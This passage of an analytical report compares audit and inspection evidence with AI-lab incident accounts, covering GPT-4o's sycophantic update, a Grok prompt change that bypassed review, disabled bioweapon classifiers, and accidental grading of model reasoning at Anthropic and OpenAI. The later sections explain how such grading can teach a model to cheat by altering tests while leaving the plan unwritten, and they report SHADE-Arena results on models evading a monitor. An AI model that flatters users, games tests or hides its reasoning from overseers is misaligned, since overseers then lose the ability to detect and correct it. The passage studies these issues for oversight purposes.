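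The table gives the approximate result in the experiment's second year, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all pollutants together.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the reformed plants, where honesty paid. Their staff had the same training and presumably the same values under both systems, so better auditors can't explain the drop. The pollution levels that auditors reported also jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. The bonus probably helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately, so they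 can't be sure.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually vary) lower than at the others. Water pollution fell, but air pollution showed no clear change. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant's pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, and in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. Honest auditing therefore reduced pollution only where the regulator would act on what it learned. An AI lab that faces no penalty for a bad but accurate assessment is in the same position as the plants slightly over the limit, which risked little from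 an honest report.

The fall in emissions is less certain than the fall in false reports. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of a few extreme readings. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system. The experiment lasted only two years, and the backcheckers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Still, the researchers tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

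### The surgical checklist

Culture and outside rules are hard to separate in the surgical safety checklist. The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote it, so for a hospital it is an external standard. But most of its 19 items involve people talking to each other. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the operation, and the surgeon describes what might go wrong. A nurse also has to feel able to stop a surgeon who skips a step.

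Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). The death rate fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 0.8% among the 3,955 studied after it, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, the improvement remained when the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients and when they analysed richer and poorer hospitals separately.

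Britain, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up national programmes by the time the results appeared, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, said the checklists should be introduced without delay.

In 2010 Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations, and found almost no change.

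| | Eight volunteer hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | 7,688 | about 216,000 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Relative fall in deaths | 47% | 8% (could be chance) |

The simplest explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals had to report their use of the checklist. They reported using it in more than 90% of operations, and some reported 100%, which is hard to believe of any new routine in a busy operating theatre. Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on medical error, argued in a commentary on the study that the checklist had probably failed because staff had not really used it. Similarly, before the reform in Gujarat, auditors reported the figure that the rules required.

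The two results may differ for other reasons. Ontario's patients had half the death rate of those in the eight-hospital study to begin with, so there was less harm to prevent. Three months may also be too short for a team to change how it works. The eight-hospital study may have overstated the checklist's effect. Its death rates amount to about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after, which is a small basis for a worldwide policy. It had no comparison group, so anything else that changed at those hospitals could have contributed, including having researchers watch the operations. The Ontario data are compatible with a fall in the odds of death of up to about 20%, but not with anything close to the 47% in the eight-hospital study.

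Later studies favour the view that implementation matters. In a trial in two Norwegian hospitals, Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical departments started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and the random order makes other explanations less likely. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals voluntarily completed a programme that trained teams and adapted the checklist to local needs. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals did not fall. But hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme are probably better run than the rest, so we can't credit the checklist with all the difference.

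Haynes and colleagues also surveyed staff at their original hospitals about teamwork and safety. Complications tended to fall most at the hospitals where attitudes improved most. This is weak evidence because there were only eight hospitals, but it is consistent with the other findings. The checklist seems to have worked best where staff wanted to use it and had help learning how. An outside body can write a good procedure and require everyone to report using it, but Ontario's experience suggests that this may have little effect other than producing the reports.

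A lab might have the same trouble with a rule requiring reviewers to confirm that scoring code can't read a model's reasoning. A reviewer could tick the box after tracing the data or after only glancing at the file name, and a regulator who collected the forms couldn't tell which. The regulator would need something like a backcheck, in which a second engineer traces the data for a random sample of approved runs.

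### Two certified disasters

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a new system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both crashes, the sensor gave a false reading.

The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, who still depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure. Boeing also made its MCAS flight-control software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

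Delegation alone is not to blame. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and flying became very safe over that time. The agency probably could not employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner itself. But delegation makes the regulator dependent on what the company's staff choose to pass on. A lab's outside assessor faces much the same danger. Even a capable assessor can examine the version of a model that the lab describes and never hear that the lab has since changed it.

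The Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi caught fire in September 2012, and more than 250 workers died. Many could not get out because of barred windows and locked doors. Weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had relied on a local partner's inspections to certify the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. The factory needed the certificate to satisfy customers abroad, and it paid the certifier.

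A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire after an extortion demand. This matters for who was to blame for the fire, but much less for judging the certificate, because fire rules exist so that people can escape whatever starts the fire, and an inspector can check for barred windows. The managers may have prepared the building for the visit and deceived the inspectors. Plants in Gujarat also knew their audit dates in advance, so they could run cleaner that day. The researchers kept the backchecks unannounced partly for this reason.

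The two disasters show what an outside check can miss when the company controls the information or the timing, though two cases are too few to estimate how often certification fails. They also make it more plausible that the Gujarat results apply elsewhere. Certificates like these can also do harm, because foreign buyers who trusted the SA8000 certificate had less reason to inspect the factory themselves.

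### What carries over to AI labs

The findings about incentives should carry over best, because they concern the assessor more than the technology. An assessor who needs repeat work from a client has a reason to be lenient, whether the client is a dye factory or an AI lab. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rules to stop labs shopping for favourable auditors, and for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

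Copying the Gujarat scheme would be difficult because there are so few labs. The Gujarat researchers could spread dozens of audit firms across hundreds of plants. An AI assessor with four or five possible clients can't afford to lose one, so the pressure to please them may be stronger than in Gujarat. Random assignment would also take a lot of time if each assessor needed months to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases, but an assessor who stays for years may become too friendly with the staff. Backchecks would be easier to introduce, because a second team could re-examine a random fifth of an assessor's findings even at a single lab.

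AI labs also change much faster than factories. A machine guard that an inspector approves is usually still in place months later. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company updates the model or the software around it. California's inspections reduced injuries partly because firms made lasting fixes. At a lab, an inspection might have a lasting effect only if it changed how staff review each new training run.

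There are also too few labs and errors to measure modest benefits. To reliably detect a 9% reduction like California's, a study would need roughly 1,800 errors in the uninspected group and slightly fewer in the inspected one, even if the errors were independent. (This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.) No lab has published close to that many. If inspection halved the number of errors, about 50 in the uninspected group would be enough. So even good studies of AI labs could miss an effect as large as the one that justifies inspecting factories, and a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that inspection doesn't help.

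Catastrophic errors are too rare to study by counting them. The injury studies mostly concern cuts, falls and strains, which happen often enough for their rates to be compared. Measures that prevent these injuries don't necessarily prevent explosions, because the causes can be different. Similarly, a lab could become very good at catching small configuration mistakes and remain exposed to a rare failure that no one there has imagined.

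A shared way of measuring is the hardest thing to transfer to AI. Gujarat's backcheckers could show that auditors were lying because both groups measured the same chemicals with the same equipment against a legal limit. AI has no agreed measure of safety on which to base an accuracy bonus. If two assessors disagree about whether a model is safe, one may be careless or biased, or they may have run different tests.

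Some narrower faults, such as scoring code with access to a model's reasoning, are easier to count. An outsider with the lab's training records could repeat the count. The lab could introduce a new check in some randomly chosen training runs before others, as the Norwegian hospitals did with their departments, and compare how many faults remain. With thousands of runs and a clear definition of the fault, even a single lab might learn whether its checks work.

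## Company accounts of release and security errors

The best descriptions of ordinary mistakes at AI labs come from the labs themselves. Since the spring of 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each explained errors in how they released or ran their models. The fuller accounts describe which checks the company had and why those checks failed. However, the company at fault wrote each account, and readers can rarely compare it with internal records.

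### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Perrow describes this kind of interaction, but OpenAI had time to test the combined model before launch and did so.

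Staff ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and the results were generally good. They also ran safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users. In an A/B test, they gave the new model to a small number of users and compared its results with the existing version's. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced employees also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

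OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for a while, but none of the release tests measured it. Managers therefore had to weigh good test results against a few colleagues' impressions. They launched the model, which OpenAI now calls the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judges such tests partly by how often users click thumbs-up, and it had just started training the model to earn thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test, even if its answers weren't good for them.

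OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and watched how people used the model over the weekend. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) late that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day, so the error lasted roughly five days.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider an early trial with volunteers, and announce even small updates. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with deception or personality, even if the metrics look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment. Kroll and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which people agree on objections in advance.

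Whether managers should have listened to the testers is harder to judge than it seems in hindsight, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year. If testers had doubts about four of them and only one was bad, blocking every update they doubted would have delayed three good updates to stop one bad one. Ignoring the testers is much harder to excuse if they had doubts only about this update.

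### An employee who bypassed review at xAI

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Grok began answering questions on various topics with false claims about violence against white South Africans. Users noticed, and xAI reversed the change within about a day.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the process "was circumvented". xAI didn't publicly identify the employee or explain how they got round the review. It promised additional checks on changes by employees and began publishing Grok's prompts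 on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

Evidently xAI's software let somebody change the live prompt without a reviewer's approval. A technical lock, like the second approval that Anthropic requires for access to model weights, could have prevented that. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an earlier incident in February. We don't know whether both changes exploited the same gap, but the first gave xAI good reason to check who could edit the prompt without approval.

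Publishing the prompts helps outsiders detect a bad change after it happens, as long as the published text is what Grok receives. It doesn't stop xAI from making changes it wants. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in July that new instructions told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. That appears to have been the company's own decision. If so, it was not a deployment error in the sense used here, and a stricter review by xAI's staff would have found no error.

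### Three faults in the machinery behind Claude

Anthropic serves its Claude models on several kinds of chip and through several cloud companies. In August 2025 its engineers introduced three faults that made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes these faults in unusual technical detail.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | 4 September, and on every platform by 18 September | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long documents |
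| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Faulty word selection | 25–26 August | 4–12 September | The most likely next word sometimes disappeared from the options |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

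Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group. It says its evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy tests. In a rough example, a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of those failed, its score would drop by about 0.6 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points. Users could still notice the problem, because somebody who sends 45 requests, each with a 0.8% chance of failing, has about a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

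The word-selection fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers found that their code for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely option, so they added a workaround. The following August they traced the problem to calculations that used different levels of numerical precision, corrected this and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a separate bug in a fast method of finding the likeliest options. That bug appeared only under certain conditions, and its behavior could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. More care would probably not have been enough to prevent the error, because the engineers believed they had found the root cause and no longer needed the workaround.

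Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase to that day's traffic change. Anthropic's privacy rules, though good security practice, also made the errors harder to find because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback.

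User reports later helped show that the third fault also affected Opus 3, an older model. On 12 September, Anthropic added it to the list of affected models in *Model output quality* (2025), a running log on the company's status page. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, added a check for unexpected characters, and replaced the fast selection method with an exact one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

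### Eleven months without a filter

Users could see that Claude was giving worse answers, but they had no such clue when Anthropic left a safeguard switched off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges, had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

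According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging. The classifiers' alerts therefore reached no one, and staff could find a dangerous conversation only by reading the raw transcripts. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many of those vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

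After it found the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

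This is somewhat reassuring about the harm, but the staff read very few transcripts outside the 62, so the conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 spots a careful attacker who spreads a question over many innocent-looking messages. It is less reassuring about the process, since The Next Web quotes Anthropic as inferring "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off. The report omitted the contractor platforms as a source of risk. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the company found the problem afterwards and has raised its rating of chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to low but not negligible. It has also corrected the February rating, which was wrong because the people who wrote it didn't know what was running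 where.

The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. This access had been possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but had relied on the outsider's report to discover it.

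A simple daily test would probably have exposed the disabled classifiers in the first week. Staff could send a harmful request through every platform, then confirm that the classifier blocks it and that a log entry appears. Because one setting controlled both the block and the log, they would have to look for the entry itself. If they waited for an alert instead, they would take its absence to mean that the classifiers were working.

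### Unpublished files on public servers

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice in March 2026. These incidents are useful evidence of how carefully the company checks what it publishes, although they were not deployment errors in the strict sense because they didn't change how any model ran.

According to BeyondMachines, a wrong setting in the company's content management system, the software that stores its web pages, exposed about 3,000 unpublished items on 26 March. Fortune (2026) obtained one of them, a draft blog post about Mythos.

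Five days later a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the full source code of Claude Code in a package on npm, a public registry from which programmers download software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the package contained a source map, a debugging file that links finished code to the readable original. The Hacker News (2026) counted more than 512,000 lines of exposed code. Anthropic withdrew the version, but people had copied the code to other sites within hours. The leak did not include model weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

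Anthropic has given much less detail about these cases than about its infrastructure faults. Its spokesperson called the code leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said the company was rolling out measures to prevent another. Human error is a poor explanation, because someone at a large software company will sooner or later include the wrong file. The more important question is why no automatic check rejected the package. BeyondMachines also reports, based on users' examination of the old package, that an earlier version of Claude Code exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. If those users are right, Anthropic had 13 months to add a check that an engineer could write in perhaps an afternoon.

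### What the companies had reason to leave out

A company that explains its own mistake chooses how far back to trace the causes. xAI blamed an employee who broke the rules, and Anthropic attributed its code leak to human error. Both explanations may be true, but they protect the managers who decided how much one person could do unchecked. OpenAI went further and criticised its own decision to launch. Even so, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called its first account of the sycophancy problem "relatively thin". The second delighted him, and he compared it to a good report on a service outage. Readers who saw only the first would have learned much less about the testers' doubts.

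Outsiders cannot check some statements in these accounts. Anthropic says, for example, that it never lowers Claude's quality because of demand or server load. Its customers had reason to suspect that it did, and the company had a commercial reason to deny it. The technical detail makes the denial more believable, since the three bugs explain the symptoms users reported, but only someone with access to the server records could confirm the denial.

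Admissions that hurt the company making them deserve more trust. Anthropic gained little obvious advantage from revealing that its classifiers had been off for eleven months, or that its previous risk rating was too low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that he thought moderately better of the company after the disclosures, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. His view assumes that Anthropic isn't silently omitting the worst ones.

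In an unusual internal check, Anthropic gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the report's section on misalignment was misleading. According to The Next Web, the model answered that the section was largely faithful but in one place more reassuring than the full record supported. It also criticized Anthropic for entirely redacting an incident that would have told readers a lot about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but the deadline kept it from revising the draft to address them fully. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an outside review of these reports but had not used it.

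Differences in candour also distort comparisons between labs, as they do with raw incident counts. Anthropic appears in most of these cases partly because it has published so much about itself, while xAI's short statement contains little for a critic to examine. The cases probably also make internal checks look worse than they are, because when a tester stops a bad model before launch, the company has no public failure to explain and usually no reason to write a post-mortem.

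### Which errors a better culture could have prevented

| Error | Why the checks failed | How long it lasted | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | No test for sycophancy, an A/B test that measured the wrong thing, and testers whom managers overruled | About 5 days | Users and OpenAI's own monitoring |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | An employee bypassed review | About a day | Users |
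| Claude quality faults | Configuration slips and a hidden bug, with tests too noisy to detect them | 8 to 44 days | Users |
| Disabled biological classifiers | A configuration slip, with no check that the classifiers were running | 11 months | Apparently Anthropic |
| Claude Code source | A packaging slip that no check caught | Copies spread within hours | An outside researcher |

A better safety culture could have made the most difference in the GPT-4o error. Testers said that something seemed off, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch because the numbers were favourable. If managers had given more weight to unexplained doubts, they could have postponed the launch for a few days to investigate. This is also the only one of these errors in which familiarity with alignment mattered much, because predicting it required knowing that rewarding a model for users' approval can teach it to flatter.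 OpenAI had people who knew this, but their research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, hadn't become part of the release process.

In the Grok case, a healthier culture might have kept an employee from thinking of changing a political answer on their own. But xAI can't rely on every employee to behave well, and a technical lock also works on those who don't.

Configuration errors most needed automated checks. They account for most of the remaining errors, and for others outside this group. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for instance, the company says a misconfigured test environment let its models reach real computer systems. A conscientious engineer can still overlook one setting among thousands. A program that inspects every package, or tests every route to a model, runs the same checks each time, even just before a deadline.

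Culture still affects whether anyone builds a program to catch these errors. xAI had an earlier incident much like its later one, and so did Anthropic, if the users' analysis is right. A lab with the habits of a high-reliability organisation would have investigated in February 2025 how a source map got into a public package, and would have automated a check to prevent it from happening again. A repeated error is therefore at least partly a cultural problem, although the first is mainly a tooling problem.

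Errors that users could see lasted from a day to about six weeks, while the one hidden from them lasted eleven months. The scoring error that exposed models' reasoning also went unnoticed through several models. The sample is small, but it fits the prediction that a lab's own habits work best against errors that quickly embarrass it or cost it money. Outside checks could therefore add the most where no complaints prompt the lab to look for an error.

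An external assessor who reviewed Anthropic's February report against the company's own list of risks would have missed the disabled classifiers, because the contractor platforms weren't on the list. Boeing's regulator was in a similar position with the 737 MAX. To find the gap, an assessor would have needed an independent inventory of every place where Anthropic's models were running and permission to send test requests to each.

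## Case comparison: reasoning graded by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both try not to score a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but both have done so by accident. Staff at both labs knew why this was dangerous, so the two cases are close to a test of whether familiarity with alignment prevents errors. They show how some errors happened despite that knowledge, but not how many errors it prevented, because there is no similar lab whose staff lacked it.

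### Why labs keep reasoning out of the score

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote, including its reasoning, in attempts that scored well. If the scorer sees only the finished work, the reasoning affects the score only by making the work better or worse, so a model that plans to cheat does not score higher by leaving the plan out of its reasoning.

This changes when the scorer can read the reasoning. Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. It can fix the program or cheat by altering the tests. The table gives invented average scores.

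| What the model does | Scorer sees only the work | Scorer also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the middle column, training teaches the model to cheat, which is a serious fault, but nothing discourages the model from writing down its plan, so staff who read the reasoning can discover the cheating and fix the task. In the last column, cheating openly scores lowest and cheating silently scores highest. The model can learn to cheat silently without intending to deceive anyone, because attempts that happen to leave out the plan score better and training makes them more common. Staff may then think they have fixed the cheating, because the admissions disappear.

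According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, training against a model's chain of thought probably affects mostly the thoughts that the model could manage without writing down. It probably does much less to improve the model's ability to do hard reasoning silently. A model that needed to work out a long deception might therefore still reveal it in its written reasoning, while a quick decision to cut a corner could go unwritten.

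Anthropic says it has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning is a full and accurate account of how it reasons. It claims only that if Mythos Preview doesn't write about a topic, the model probably isn't working through that topic in many sophisticated steps. Even this limited evidence is worth protecting, because staff have few other ways to find out why a model did something.

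Both labs had made the norm public. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on chains of thought and to keep testing how well people can monitor them. Because this covers only "strong" pressure, a lab could score reasoning in a small share of attempts and still claim to meet the aim. Anthropic's wording was stricter. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

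### Three exposures at Anthropic

Anthropic's training also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, to the scoring. Redwood attributes this to Anthropic's unclear priorities at the time about whether to avoid such exposure. It bases this explanation on Anthropic's pilot risk report for Opus 4, completed in October (Anthropic, 2025). Redwood credits both Anthropic and METR's outside evaluators (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025) with clearing the matter up.

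In the Opus 4 case, Anthropic failed to turn what it knew into a decision. This was probably not a deployment error in the strict sense, because staff can't fail to carry out an intention that their company hasn't settled on. Anthropic then seems to have made the decision. It says its work on the risk report and with the reviewers supported training changes intended to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

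The next two exposures happened despite the policy. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the scoring take account of the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Most of these episodes came late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. This made the error worse, since a model's reasoning about such requests seems especially likely to contain something a scorer would mark down.

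The larger error, which Anthropic disclosed in April 2026, affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes. It occurred in three areas of training: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's staff had therefore found a tiny error in Opus 4.6's training and missed a larger one. Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for the larger error in Opus 4.6, but if it also affected about 8% of episodes, it affected at least 800 times as many as the smaller one. A random search of the training records would almost certainly have found the larger error first. More likely, someone came across the smaller one while working on those particular tasks, and nobody then searched the rest.

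The larger error exposed the model's reasoning in 8% of episodes, but it probably changed the score in fewer. In some of these episodes, the grader was probably a program that ignored the reasoning, such as one that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, so training put no pressure on the reasoning. However, Anthropic says the reasoning also reached preference models in some cases. These models are trained to judge which of several responses is better, and one could easily mark down a response whose reasoning admits to cutting corners.

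The April account may not be final. thezvi's commentary on the company's August Risk Report has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot" and another about training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

### OpenAI's scan of its past training

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed its own cases of accidentally graded reasoning in a post called *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. Language models scored each attempt after reading a transcript of it. In some of the training for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, the transcripts included the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used an affected scorer in 1.5% of attempts, according to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of the post.

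OpenAI's 1.5% looks much better than Anthropic's 8%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Redwood couldn't tell whether the 1.5% referred to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only to the portion with the fault. The scorers also differed, since OpenAI's were all language models, which can react to anything they read, while some of Anthropic's were probably simple programs.

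The clearer difference is how OpenAI found the fault, because an automatic scan of past training doesn't depend on somebody opening the right file.

Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood had praised the company for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping this pressure off its models' reasoning. Redwood had some grounds for this, since OpenAI's models, such as the earlier o3, seemed quite willing to write down that they intended to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that some OpenAI staff were working hard to protect the reasoning. Both points may still be true, but a model can reason openly in general even if its developer scored the reasoning in a small share of attempts, and hard-working staff can miss a setting. OpenAI may not have known about the fault when Redwood wrote. If so, even well-informed outsiders were judging the lab's process by its reputation and its models' behaviour, neither of which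 could reveal the fault.

### Estimating the damage

OpenAI investigated whether the exposure had made its models' reasoning less trustworthy. First, it compared scorers that could read the reasoning with scorers that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two scorers without access agreed when given slightly different instructions, so access had no easily measurable effect on the scores.

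OpenAI then looked at its monitorability score, a measure of how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found that the fault had not changed the score. It didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

It also described experiments with different amounts of training on scored reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had, and the researchers found no change in the reasoning on their measures. Redwood broadly agreed that large damage was unlikely, though it warned that these tests could miss a rare but important change.

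The repeated training run is the most convincing evidence because it comes closest to a controlled experiment. If OpenAI had only watched the score during the original run, it could have missed damage from the fault, because some other part of training might have improved the reasoning enough to offset that damage.

Anthropic is less certain about its own models. It says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets plausible. Some of its test results are worrying. In a test called SHADE-Arena, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tell it to complete both without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Mythos Preview later completed the side task undetected in about 3.8% of transcripts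 with long reasoning, compared with roughly none for earlier models.

These results fit the theory that scoring taught the models to be more discreet, but they don't establish it. More capable models may just be better at keeping a secret when instructed to. Anthropic suggested two other explanations for the change in Opus 4.6. One is that its training began with examples of reasoning by earlier models. The other is that the model sometimes wrote out its thinking in its answers, which Anthropic does score, so it could have learned there to make its thinking look better. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to repeat at least part of the training without the error.

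The first of these explanations involves several generations of models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older models, which had learned from still older ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A later model could inherit that habit even if its own scorers never saw its reasoning.

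Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It thinks Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but it doesn't think the accidental scoring is the main cause. If Redwood is right, a lab could prevent every accident of this kind and still have models that leave a lot out of their written reasoning. The accidents would then be better evidence of how reliably a lab follows its own rules than of how far anyone can trust its models' reasoning.

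### What a hundred checks would have found

Redwood thinks Anthropic should have changed its process after it found the first error in Opus 4.6. It suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for preventing this across all tasks. It estimates that one person could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and could have set up a process to catch most faulty tasks before training in a couple of weeks.

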